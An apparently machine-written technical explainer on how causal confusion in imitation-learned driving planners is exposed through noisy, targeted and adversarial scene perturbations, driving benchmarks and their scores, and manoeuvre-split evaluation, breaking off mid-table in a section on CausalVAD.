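# Testing autonomous driving planners with noisy and adversarial scenes that expose causal confusion

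## What causal confusion is and how driving planners are tested

A driving planner is the part of an autonomous driving system that outputs the path the car will follow over the next few seconds. Many planners are now neural networks that learn from recordings of human driving. Such networks are prone to causal confusion, which means they rely on something that accompanies the right action in the recordings but does not cause it. Suppose a car is moving at 50 km/h in a clear lane when a van cuts in ten metres ahead. A human driver would brake, but a causally confused planner may output a path that continues at 50 km/h, because in the recordings a car doing 50 km/h was nearly always still doing about 50 km/h a second later. The van is visible in the camera images, but the images have too little influence on the path. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes this as "driving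 by inertia" and warns that at high speed, with a sudden obstacle ahead, the resulting path can be fatal.

Ordinary benchmark scores can hide causal confusion because most recorded driving doesn't trigger the errors it causes. Researchers therefore alter the scenes by falsifying the speed reading, degrading the camera images, or adding and removing other vehicles, and then see how the planned path changes.

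### How a planner learns the wrong cue

Older driving systems pass information through separate modules. One detects objects, another predicts where they will go, and a planner, often a set of hand-written rules, chooses the path. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines an end-to-end system as one that takes in raw sensor data, outputs a plan or control commands, and learns as a single unit. Researchers use "planner" to mean either the last module of an older system or a whole end-to-end network.

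Most of these networks learn by imitation learning, which means training a planner to reproduce what an expert driver did. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the training procedure looks for the network parameters θ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(s),\,a)\big]$$

where *s* is what the sensors and instruments registered at one moment, *a* is what the expert did next, π<sub>θ</sub>(*s*) is the planner's output, and ℓ measures the distance between the two. The formula has no term for the expert's reasons. Any input that helps to predict *a* lowers the loss, whether or not the expert paid attention to it.

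Ego status is one of a planner's most helpful inputs. It consists of readings that describe the car itself (the ego vehicle), such as speed, acceleration and yaw angle. Definitions vary, and *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of the same name, also counts the navigation command (left, straight or right). A planner needs some of this information, because it cannot judge braking distance without knowing the car's speed. But cars move smoothly, so current speed also predicts the expert's next action for reasons unrelated to the traffic. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car stopped at a red light. For many consecutive frames, the speed is zero and the driver holds the brake. A network can fit those frames equally well with the rule "brake when the light is red" or "brake when the speed is zero", and the two rules lead to different actions only when the light turns green.

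The effect got its name from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), in which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe a network that brakes only when the brake light on its own dashboard is on. When the misleading cue is the expert's previous action, researchers call it the copycat problem, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats as a specific but widespread form of causal confusion. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists another shortcut, which is relying on the target point, a location ahead on the route that some planners receive as a navigation hint.

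Testing on fresh recordings does little to expose causal confusion, because they come from the same kind of driver on the same kind of road, where the spurious cue still predicts the right action. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) concludes that a low error against recorded human paths reveals little about whether a planner reasons over the scene or exploits spurious regularities.

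### Noise, targeted perturbations and adversarial scenes

Papers on the robustness of planners often run together three experiments that answer different questions.

Adding random noise imitates the errors of real equipment and requires no hypothesis about which input matters. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues added uniform noise to the size and position of every detected road user for the nuPlan benchmark. They set the variance by comparing the output of a detector that runs live in the car with that of a slower, more accurate one that runs afterwards. Such a test measures how much performance falls. If the noise is too small to change which action the scene calls for, the plan should barely change, and a large drop in score counts as a failure. The drop alone does not identify which cue the planner was using.

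A targeted perturbation changes one suspected cue and holds the rest of the scene fixed, to find out whether the planner uses that cue. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) did this with VAD, a widely used end-to-end planner. They first gave it snowy, foggy or blank images with the true speed, and then true images with a false speed. What counts as failure depends on the change, so a study has to define the right response before it can count failures. If a researcher deletes a parked car that stands well clear of the road, any sizeable change in the plan is a failure. If the researcher adds a pedestrian in the car's path, the failure is a plan that stays the same. A false speed reading falls between these cases. Some response to it is correct, because a car at 60 km/h needs more room to stop than one at 30 km/h, but it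 should not cancel the decision to brake for a van ahead.

To create an adversarial scene, researchers let an algorithm adjust the scene until a given planner fails, rather than choosing the change in advance. Chen and colleagues describe several such methods, including AdvSim, which alters the trajectories of other road users while keeping them physically plausible, and KING, which follows gradients through a model of vehicle motion to find small changes that lead to a crash. These methods test whether any failure exists within the space searched, though a weak search may miss one. A crash should count against the planner only if a competent driver could have avoided it, since an algorithm with enough freedom can always create an unavoidable crash. One avoidable crash proves that the planner can fail, but does not show how often it would fail in traffic or which cue misled it.

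In the van example, a noise test would shift the van's detected position by a few centimetres. A targeted perturbation would leave the van unchanged and falsify the speed reading. An adversarial search would vary the timing and angle of the cut-in until the planner hit the van.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the planner receives recorded sensor data from one moment and outputs a path, which a program compares with the path the human drove. Nothing executes the plan. The test starts again from the human's position at the next moment, so even an extremely wrong path has no consequences for the next one, as Li and colleagues point out. Open-loop tests are popular because they are inexpensive and use real images, but they penalise sound driving that differs from the recording. Chen and colleagues give the example of merging into a turning lane, where merging now or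 later may both be fine but the data contains only one of them.

Open-loop tests can also hide causal confusion, because the speed given to the planner is always the human driver's. Half a second after the van cuts in, the human has begun to brake and the recorded speed is falling, so a planner that merely extrapolates its speed will output a slowing path and appear to have reacted to the van.

A closed-loop test removes that help because the planner drives in simulation, where its actions determine what it sees next. If it fails to brake, its speed reading stays high, so it tends to plan another path at the same speed and gets closer to the van. Closed-loop tests are less realistic, since rendered images differ from real ones and simulated traffic does not behave quite like people, but Chen and colleagues still recommend them wherever they are available. The two methods can rank planners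 in opposite orders. On nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues' learned planner beat a rule-based one by 0.90 to 0.30 in open loop but lost to it by 0.68 to 0.73 in closed loop.

### The benchmarks

nuScenes is a collection of real drives in clips of about 20 seconds, originally made for perception tasks such as object detection. Researchers later adopted it for open-loop planning, though it has no official planning score and laboratories have computed theirs in different ways. By Li and colleagues' count, 73.9% of its data shows a car driving straight ahead.

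nuPlan holds 1,282 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, with sensor recordings for 128 of those hours. Its simulator runs in open or closed loop and gives planners object positions and maps rather than images. Other vehicles either replay their recorded motion or obey the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule that sets each vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead; pedestrians and cyclists always replay the recording.

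NAVSIM reuses nuPlan's recordings and falls between the two kinds of test. The planner receives real sensor data once and outputs a path. A simulator then drives that path for four seconds among road users who follow their recorded motion regardless of what the car does. NAVSIM excludes scenes in which holding speed and direction constant scored above 0.8, and scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8, which usually indicated faulty annotation. This filtering lowered the score of the constant speed and direction baseline from 79% to 22%. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes a second version that adds scenes in which the ego vehicle starts from a shifted or rotated position.

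CARLA is an open-source simulator that renders camera and lidar data and runs fully in closed loop. Its official Leaderboard v2 test routes are 7 to 10 kilometres long and full of difficult situations, so planners tended to score too low for useful comparison.

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests planners in the CARLA simulator on 220 routes of about 150 metres, each containing a single situation. The routes cover 44 kinds of situation, with five routes for each, and several of these kinds are cut-ins. The training data is two million frames of driving by another model, Think2Drive, so a planner trained on it learns to imitate a model rather than a human driver.

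### The scores

Open-loop studies on nuScenes mostly report two figures. The L2 error is the straight-line distance in metres between the planned and the recorded position, usually averaged over horizons of 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The collision rate is the percentage of planned paths that overlap another object. Earlier code checked the path every half second and recorded the fraction of checks with an overlap, so a path that hit a car at one of six checks counted as one sixth of a collision. Li and colleagues count it as one whole collision. They also turn the simulated car along its path, whereas earlier code kept it facing its original direction even through a bend. They add a curb collision rate for paths that cross the edge of the road.

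NAVSIM's PDM score takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses the same function to choose among candidate paths. For each scene,

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

*NC* (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user. *DAC* (drivable area compliance) drops to 0 if the car leaves the road. *EP* (ego progress) compares the distance covered with an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone. *TTC* (time to collision) is 0 if at any point the car's current course would bring it too close to a crash, and otherwise 1. *C* (comfort) checks acceleration and jerk. A path with *EP* = 0.9 that is otherwise perfect scores 0.96. If the car brakes so late for the van that *TTC* is 0, the path scores 0.54, and if the car hits the van, it scores 0. *S2Planner*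 (2026) warns that the formula applies to each scene separately, so multiplying the averaged columns of a results table does not reproduce the overall score.

The second version of NAVSIM uses an extended score, EPDMS. According to *SparseDriveV2* (2026), EPDMS adds driving direction and traffic lights to the multiplied factors, and lane keeping and another comfort measure to the weighted average. Neither the PDM score nor EPDMS measures how a planner would respond to new information half a second later, because the planner never receives any. *NAVSIM* cautions that a high PDM score does not always mean good closed-loop driving, and recommends CARLA as a complement.

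Bench2Drive's success rate is the share of routes on which the car reaches its destination in the allotted time without breaking a rule. Its driving score gives partial credit:

$$\text{Driving score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{completion}_i \times \prod_j p_{i,j}$$

Here *n* is the number of routes and each *p* is the penalty factor for one infraction. A car that completes 90% of a route scores 90 if it commits no infractions, 63 if it runs one red light (a factor of 0.7) and 44.1 if it runs two. Jia and colleagues argue for short routes because these penalties accumulate on long ones.

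A perturbation study computes such a score on both the clean scene and the altered one. The absolute loss is how much worse the score gets. It is the clean score minus the perturbed score for the PDM score, driving score and success rate, where higher is better. The order is reversed for the L2 error and collision rate, where lower is better. The relative loss is the absolute loss divided by the clean score, which can be misleading when the clean score is very small. For example, a collision rate that rises from 0.1% to 0.3% has tripled, but only two more paths in a thousand end in a collision.

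### Where a scene can be perturbed

Researchers can intervene at any point between the world and the car's movement, or in the choice of scenes. The internal queries in the table are vectors in the planner's network that each represent one detected object or map element.

| Place | Typical change | What a sound planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Ego status | False speed, missing motion history | Adjusts its braking distance, still yields to the van |
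| Sensors | Fog, glare, blank images, a camera out of alignment | Keeps its plan in light fog, does not drive on as normal when blind |
| Detections | Misplaced, resized or missing object boxes | Ignores errors of a few centimetres |
| Other road users | A parked car removed, a pedestrian added | Responds only to those that affect its path |
| Internal queries | Noise on one object's vector, or its deletion | Responds as it would to the same change in the object |
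| Vehicle motion | A shifted starting position, inexact steering | Returns to its lane |
| Mix of scenes | Fewer turns in training, more in the test | Handles turns as well as straight roads |

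## Why imitation can teach the wrong cause, and what a perturbation can prove

An effect of braking can predict braking as well as a cause of braking can. In de Haan and colleagues' brake-light example, two networks differ only in their input. Network A gets an image of the windscreen and dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. B gets the same image with the dashboard masked. Braking lasts for many frames, so the light is on in most frames where the driver brakes, and A learns to brake when the light is on. B cannot see the light, so it has to rely on whether a pedestrian is ahead. Both reach a low training loss, but only B drives well on the road. A cannot start braking, because the light stays off until the brake is pressed.

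This is a thought experiment. The paper's evidence comes from simulated tasks: MountainCar, where a car must climb out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, de Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on the same demonstrations under two conditions. In the confounded condition, the input included the expert's previous action, as an extra number or as a digit in the corner of the game screen. In the original condition, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screens had no digit.

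All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When they took control, the original networks approached the expert's score with more demonstrations, while the confounded ones needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the confounded network had the lower error on held-out demonstrations but played worse, so choosing between the two by held-out error would have meant picking the wrong one.

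De Haan and colleagues cite driving results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V with and without the car's past path as input.

| Measure | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

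The extra input lowered the held-out error, whereas ordinary overfitting would have raised it. But the collision counts vary a lot, and removing the past path removes all the information it carries, so the comparison can't show which cue caused the harm. De Haan and colleagues attribute the harm to the change of driver. In training, the path comes from an expert who brakes when necessary, but on the road it comes from the network's own earlier actions, including its mistakes.

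### Searching for the right causes

De Haan and colleagues' remedy treats the problem as a choice among causal graphs. If the input has *n* variables, each either is or isn't a cause of the expert's action, which gives 2<sup>n</sup> possible graphs. They train one network to cover all of them. At each training step they draw a random graph *G*, written as a string of *n* zeros and ones, and compute

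$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G])$$

where *X* is the input and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so that every variable marked 0 disappears. The network also receives *G*, which lets it learn a different rule for each graph.

To pick a graph, the second stage needs information that the demonstrations don't contain. In policy execution mode, the algorithm runs the network under a sampled graph for a whole episode, records the total reward, and raises the probability of graphs that scored well. In expert query mode, it collects the situations where the actions differ most between graphs and asks the expert what to do there. Hopper's 14 variables give 16,384 graphs, so de Haan and colleagues fit a weight to each variable from the graphs they have sampled instead of trying every graph.

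Policy execution found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper and came close to the original condition's reward within tens of episodes. On Hopper, generative adversarial imitation learning needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well. Querying the expert also helped on these two tasks and took far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels situations the imitator gets into. Expert queries did not work on the Atari games, where policy execution still did.

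The method assumes that each variable represents one quantity. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's variables so that each one mixed several quantities, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Quantities are mixed in much the same way in camera pixels, so for the games the researchers first had to train another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 features.

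*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* objects that the method was shown only in simplified environments with a misleading variable deliberately added, and that it needs access to the environment during training. The second requirement is serious for a car, because executing a policy built on the wrong graph means letting the car drive when it may ignore pedestrians. In practice the method therefore calls for a simulator, and de Haan and colleagues accept that putting a human expert into dangerous situations may be impossible. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, need neither expert queries nor rewards, but they do need to choose the state in which the system starts. They prove that under certain assumptions their algorithm never masks a true cause. Their demonstrations are also small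 control tasks, CartPole and Reacher.

### The causal graph and the backdoor formula

A causal model states which variables influence which. It therefore predicts the effects of interventions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains, where a table of correlations only describes what tends to occur together. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, use a graph with three variables to describe the problem in driving planners:

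$$Z \to S, \qquad Z \to Y, \qquad S \to Y$$

*S* is the scene as the perception system represents it, *Y* is the driver's action, and *Z* is the context, such as the road layout. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the physics-grounded audit mentioned earlier, uses the same graph and adds weather, traffic density and biases in data collection to the context. *Z* is a confounder because it influences both *S* and *Y*. The route S ← Z → Y, called a backdoor path, would make *S* and *Y* correlate even if the scene had no effect on the driver.

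The choice of confounder depends on how the researcher draws the causal graph. In the brake light example, de Haan and colleagues name the previous state and action as the confounder, while *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) names the road hazard, which makes the expert brake and so switches on the light. In both graphs, the light is only a spurious cue.

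Tang and colleagues give the example of a data set in which other cars brake mostly at intersections. A planner trained on it may learn to slow down because of the intersection itself. It would then brake for no reason at empty intersections and react sluggishly to a braking car elsewhere.

The backdoor formula, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, separates the influence of the scene from that of the context:

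$$P(Y \mid do(S=s)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid S=s, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

The notation *do*(S=s) means setting *S* to *s* from outside, which cuts the arrow from *Z* to *S*. The formula weights each context by how often it occurs overall, whereas the ordinary conditional probability P(Y | S=s) weights it by how often it occurs when *S*=*s*.

The following numbers are invented to show the difference. Here *S* is whether the car in front (the lead car) brakes, and *Y* is whether the ego vehicle brakes.

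| Context | Share of scenes | Lead car brakes | Ego brakes if lead brakes | Ego brakes if lead doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 20% | 80% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Elsewhere | 80% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The lead car brakes in 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% of scenes, and two thirds of those are at intersections. When it doesn't brake, only about 5% of scenes are at intersections. The observed probabilities of the ego vehicle braking are therefore

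$$P(Y \mid S{=}1) = \tfrac{2}{3}(0.90) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.70) \approx 0.83$$

$$P(Y \mid S{=}0) \approx 0.053(0.50) + 0.947(0.05) \approx 0.07$$

which is a gap of about 0.76. With the backdoor formula, intersections keep their 20% share in both cases:

$$P(Y \mid do(S{=}1)) = 0.2(0.90) + 0.8(0.70) = 0.74$$

$$P(Y \mid do(S{=}0)) = 0.2(0.50) + 0.8(0.05) = 0.14$$

The causal gap is 0.60. The remaining 0.16 of the observed gap, about a fifth, exists because a braking lead car is also a sign of an intersection.

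To use the formula, a researcher must know *Z*, include every common cause in it, and have examples of both braking and non-braking lead cars in each context. Recordings lack complete context labels, so CausalVAD instead uses prototypes obtained by clustering a planner's internal representations.

### Why a good driver may still use the context

The causal gap of 0.60 describes the lead car's average influence, and it would be a mistake to use it as a driving rule. In the invented data, drivers with no braking car ahead brake ten times as often at intersections as on the open road, for good reasons such as crossing traffic, pedestrians and poor sight lines. A planner that averaged out the context would brake with probability 0.14 in both places. It would then brake far too rarely at intersections and almost three times as often as it should on the open road.

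A planner that can detect the intersection needs P(Y | S, Z), the four braking probabilities in the table, rather than the average. Ordinary imitation can learn these probabilities given enough examples of each combination. Once the planner takes *Z* into account, the backdoor path no longer biases its estimate of the lead car's effect. Imitation goes wrong when the planner can't observe the relevant context, or when its internal representation doesn't separate the intersection from the braking car.

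Other context should have no influence on the planner. Guo and colleagues describe a planner that slows near a particular building façade because drivers in the recordings often slowed there. The façade and the intersection can occupy the same place in the graph, so deciding which one should influence the planner requires knowledge of driving. Researchers who claim to have removed confounding should therefore check that their planner still slows at a blind junction when no other car is braking.

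### Why recordings alone may not reveal the cue

Causal discovery algorithms try to identify the true causes from the recordings alone, without any intervention, by testing which variables still carry information about the action once others are known. They rely on faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independence between variables beyond what the causal graph implies.

De Haan and colleagues show the assumption failing in MountainCar. They measured how many bits of information each input carried about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits and the misleading previous action carried 0.654, so these figures could not separate the causes from the previous action. Given the previous state and action, the figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 respectively, and an algorithm using them would classify none of the three as a cause. This happens because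 the simulator is deterministic, so the previous state and action fix the current state exactly. The current state therefore adds no information, even though the expert acts on it.

Another approach compares data from several environments, such as different cities or weather conditions. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the principle that a causal model should predict equally well when someone intervenes on the variables, whereas a non-causal model may go badly wrong. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this idea into a training method for neural networks. They imagine photographs of cows, 80% of them taken on green pasture in one country and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies, so a classifier should drop it. The shape of the cow is equally informative in both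 countries, so it should stay. Formally, the method looks for

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

where Φ turns the input into features, *w* turns the features into a prediction, and R<sup>e</sup> is the average error in environment *e*. The condition requires one and the same *w* to be the best choice in every environment.

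Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization on handwritten digits coloured red or green. A digit's shape predicted its label 75% of the time. Its colour predicted the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test. Invariant risk minimization reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, not far from the 73.0% test accuracy of a network given the digits in grey.

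This success depends on the difference between 80% and 90%. If the colour had matched the label 90% of the time in both training environments, the colour rule would also have met the condition, and the method would have had no basis for rejecting it. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers on environments with such a difference in every experiment. When they reversed the misleading cue at test time, invariant risk minimization beat ordinary training by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. They note that in earlier language studies, environments that came with the data, such as genres of text, brought little benefit.

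Invariant risk minimization also has theoretical limits. For linear models, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that the method relies on misleading features when there are no more training environments than dimensions of those features. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the version with a linear *w* can fail to find the invariant rule even with infinitely many environments. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) finds that badly chosen test environments give a false sense of invariance.

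For driving, the greater obstacle is probably that the cue is so stable. Current speed predicts the next action in both Boston and Singapore. The link may be stronger or weaker on a motorway than in a congested centre, but it will be present in ordinary recordings from any city.

Guo and colleagues call a cue that holds in every training environment a global spurious correlation, and attribute the failure of invariance methods to the faithfulness assumption. Strictly, that explanation fits a cue that duplicates the true cause exactly. Each then makes the other redundant, and this violates faithfulness because the causal graph doesn't imply that independence. If the cue is imperfect but equally strong everywhere, faithfulness may hold, but the environments lack the variation that invariance methods rely on. In both cases, more recordings of the same kind won't help.

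### What an intervention adds

An intervention creates combinations that the recordings lack. In de Haan and colleagues' example, someone could switch on the brake light while the road is clear. The expert would keep driving, which would show that the light doesn't cause the expert to brake.

Perturbation studies of planners apply the same logic to the network instead of the expert. This is easier, because a trained planner is a function that a researcher can run on any input as often as necessary. The researcher sets the altered input directly, so no hidden context can have produced both the alteration and the new plan. If everything else stays fixed and the planner has no random component, any difference between the two plans is the effect of the change. Guo and colleagues use this to define the reliance of a plan on object *i*:

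$$r_i = \lVert f(Q,e) - f_{\setminus i}(Q,e) \rVert_2$$

Here *Q* is the planner's set of queries, *e* is the ego status, and f<sub>∖i</sub> is the plan with the query for object *i* replaced by a neutral vector. The formula measures how far the planned path moves.

A large *r<sub>i</sub>* proves that the planner uses the object in that scene, but not that it is wrong to use it. To judge whether it is wrong, Guo and colleagues check whether the object could physically affect the car's route. This check is based on geometry, which doesn't depend on the training data.

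A plan that stays the same after a perturbation is weaker evidence than one that changes. The planner may rely on the cue in other scenes, or it may have a second source for the same information. If a researcher blanks the speed reading but leaves several past camera frames, the planner can still estimate its speed from them and drive by inertia as before. To rule this out, the researcher has to remove the speed reading and the past frames together.

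Some newer driving models can explain their actions in words, but these explanations cannot replace perturbation tests. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites results from the CausalDriveBench benchmark, where models' accuracy on questions about causes was uncorrelated with the accuracy of their planned paths.

### When the altered input is impossible

Every informative perturbation breaks a pattern that held in the training data, so the planner's input is always at least slightly unfamiliar. If the change goes too far, the result becomes hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher sets the speed reading to zero while the cameras show the car moving fast along a motorway, and the planned path swerves off the road. The planner may rely too heavily on the speed reading, or it may be responding erratically to a combination that no real drive could produce. Arjovsky and colleagues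 observe that, without prior knowledge, we have no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the range of inputs covered by its training environments.

Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by choosing values that are ordinary on their own, so that only the combination is new. For example, a reading of 40 km/h in a car doing 50 km/h is false but believable. They can also increase the error in steps. If the planned path gets steadily shorter as the false speed falls, the planner is probably relying on speed. A sudden swerve at one extreme value instead suggests that the input is unfamiliar. As a control, researchers can make an equally unusual change to something harmless, such as the colour of the sky. If that disturbs the plan just as much, the study has found a general weakness to unfamiliar inputs and has no evidence of a specific misleading cue.

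Removing a parked car from a simulated street is less of a problem than erasing the car's vector inside the network, because a camera could have recorded the edited street. After the vector is erased, the remaining vectors may still contain information about the car, and there may be no real scene that would produce that combination.

A planner's failure on an impossible scene can still matter for safety if faulty equipment could produce the same input. A speed sensor that sticks at zero on a motorway is rare but possible, and a planner that swerves in response is dangerous whether or not causal confusion is the cause.

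## Splitting the benchmark by manoeuvre and place to measure data bias

Before altering any scene, researchers can sort the existing ones into groups, such as straight driving and turns, and compare a planner's scores across them. This observational design uses recordings and planner outputs a laboratory already has. It can show whether an uneven mix of training scenes, known as data bias, has left the planner weak in the situations it saw least. If nearly all the training recordings show straight driving, a planner may learn to keep going straight by default, and a test with the same mix would rarely penalise it for that.

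### Losses, gaps and averages

The absolute and relative loss from perturbation studies also work for groups of scenes. With *M*<sub>ref</sub> as the score under a reference condition and *M*<sub>new</sub> as the score under the condition of interest, they are

$$L_{\text{abs}} = \sigma\,(M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{ref}}), \qquad L_{\text{rel}} = \frac{L_{\text{abs}}}{M_{\text{ref}}}$$

where σ is +1 for scores that should be low and −1 for scores that should be high, so that a positive loss always means worse driving.

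A group comparison has no clean scene to serve as the reference, so the researcher chooses one group, usually the most common. The gap between groups is then an absolute loss:

$$\text{gap} = \sigma\,(M_{\text{turning}} - M_{\text{straight}})$$

The formula is the same, but the evidence is weaker because the two scores in each gap come from different scenes, which may not be equally hard.

Benchmarks usually publish an overall score, which weights each group by its share *p<sub>g</sub>* of the test samples. The alternative is an equal-weight average over the *G* groups:

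$$M_{\text{overall}} = \sum_g p_g M_g, \qquad M_{\text{equal}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g M_g$$

The equal-weight average keeps common situations from outweighing rare ones, but it depends on how the researcher defines the groups. If left and right turns are separate groups alongside straight driving, turns get two thirds of the weight, compared with half if they form one group. *SteerVLA* (2026) tests a driving model on 11 rare kinds of situation from Bench2Drive and weights each kind by its number of routes. Neither average predicts how often a car will crash in a particular city, which would require weights that match the traffic there.

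### How the mix can decide a ranking

Straight driving makes up 73.9% of nuScenes, so a crude rule can score well on it. Li and colleagues tested a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed. Its average L2 error was 0.83 m, against 1.25 m for VAD without ego status, and their collision rates were nearly the same (1.08% and 1.09%). The comparison is a little unfair to VAD, since the rule uses the car's speed. But the rule also crossed the curb on 8.62% of paths, compared with 3.82% for VAD, and the two usual scores, L2 error and collision rate, don't measure curb crossings.

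The data has other limitations besides straight driving. *TAD-E2E* (2025) describes nuScenes as too small, with simple scenes and too little variety in how people drive, and introduces a data set 25 times as large.

Li and colleagues put the share of turning scenes in the evaluation data at 13%. This figure and the 73.9% don't add up to 100%, probably because one is based on the shape of the driven paths and the other on the navigation command, which can be "straight" even when the road bends.

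To see how much this mix matters, they compared two versions of a simple planner, BEV-Planner. Both versions convert camera images into a grid of features seen from above and predict a path from that grid, without using ego status. The second version also learns to detect map elements such as lane dividers and road boundaries. The table shows their collision rates, averaged over 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The last column is calculated from the two groups.

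| Planner | Straight | Turning | Gap (points) | Published overall rate | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEV-Planner | 0.40% | 2.25% | 1.85 | 0.59% | 1.33% |
| BEV-Planner with map task | 0.91% | 0.78% | −0.13 | 0.89% | 0.85% |

The plain version looks safer on the benchmark's own mix of manoeuvres, but the version with the map task looks safer when manoeuvres are weighted equally. The ranking depends on the share of turns in the test. The two versions would tie if turns made up about 26% of it, and the map version would look safer above that share.

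Li and colleagues suggest that lane information helps in turns but adds little on straight roads, where it may even interfere. They conclude that the small share of turns in the test makes perception look less useful than it is.

The choice of score matters as well. In turns, the map version has fewer collisions but strays further from the human's path. The plain version has the lower L2 error in both groups, at 0.51 m against 0.97 m on straight roads and 0.81 m against 0.89 m in turns, so it ranks first on L2 error however the groups are weighted.

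The published figures are slightly inconsistent in two places. With 13% turns, the plain version's overall collision rate should be 0.64%, not 0.59%. Its straight-road L2 error is given as 0.48 m, but the values at 1, 2 and 3 seconds average 0.51 m. Neither discrepancy affects the reversal.

Some of the map version's advantage in turns may come from its starting weights, which were already trained to detect map elements, rather than from the map task. When Li and colleagues gave the plain version the same starting weights, its overall collision rate fell from 0.59% to 0.42%, but their split by manoeuvre does not include this version.

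### Why whole scenes must be resampled

A collision rate in turns may depend on very few events. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes of 20 seconds each (*DIVER*, 2025). Sampling every half second gives about 6,000 samples, of which roughly 780 would be turns. At the 3-second horizon, the plain BEV-Planner collided in 4.84% of turning samples and the map version in 2.05%, or about 38 and 16 planned paths.

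Those paths are not independent. Each covers three seconds and a new one starts every half second, so six consecutive paths can all run into the same stopped car. The map version's 16 collisions might come from as few as three situations.

An interval calculated as if every frame were a separate observation will therefore be far too narrow. The usual remedy is to resample whole scenes, a method called the cluster bootstrap. From a test set of *N* scenes, the researcher draws *N* scenes at random with replacement, keeping all the frames of each, so some scenes appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher computes the gap on this new set, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. When comparing two planners, the researcher should score both on the same draws so that a difficult scene affects both.

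Suppose a test has five turning scenes of 40 frames each, and a planner collides in ten frames of one scene and nowhere else. Its collision rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%. Treating the frames as independent gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%. Resampling whole scenes gives 0% to 15%, because about a third of the resamples leave out the scene with the collisions and some include it three times.

A rule of thumb from survey statistics expresses the same problem as a loss of sample size:

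$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of frames, *m* the number of frames per scene, and ρ the correlation between two frames of the same scene. Turning-nuScenes, a subset that several recent papers use to test how planners handle turns, has 680 samples from only 17 scenes, according to *PrismAD* (2026). If ρ were 0.3, those 680 samples would carry about as much information as 54 independent ones.

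Resampling can't measure uncertainty when a group has no collisions, as with the map version of BEV-Planner in turns at the 1-second horizon. Every resample also has no collisions, so the interval has zero width. But a planner that gets through 17 independent scenes without a collision could still collide in up to 16% of such scenes, at 95% confidence.

Li and colleagues' tables give no intervals, so it is unclear how well the reversal between the two versions would hold on other turns. *RoCA* (2025) handles the same problem in rare nuScenes manoeuvres, such as overtaking and three-point turns, by reporting the L2 error but not the collision rate, which it treats as statistically unstable with so few samples.

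### A smaller gap in CausalVAD

Tang and colleagues use the same split to argue that their planner, CausalVAD, avoids the bias in the data. They expect ordinary training on nuScenes to teach a planner to go straight by default. CausalVAD is supposed to prevent this by subtracting an estimate of the scene's context from the planner's internal representations. They compare it with VAD-tiny, the smaller version of VAD on which they built it.

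| Planner | L2, straight | L2, turning | Absolute loss | Relative loss | Published overall L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-tiny | 0.75 m | 1.07 m | 0.32 m | 43% | 0.74 m |
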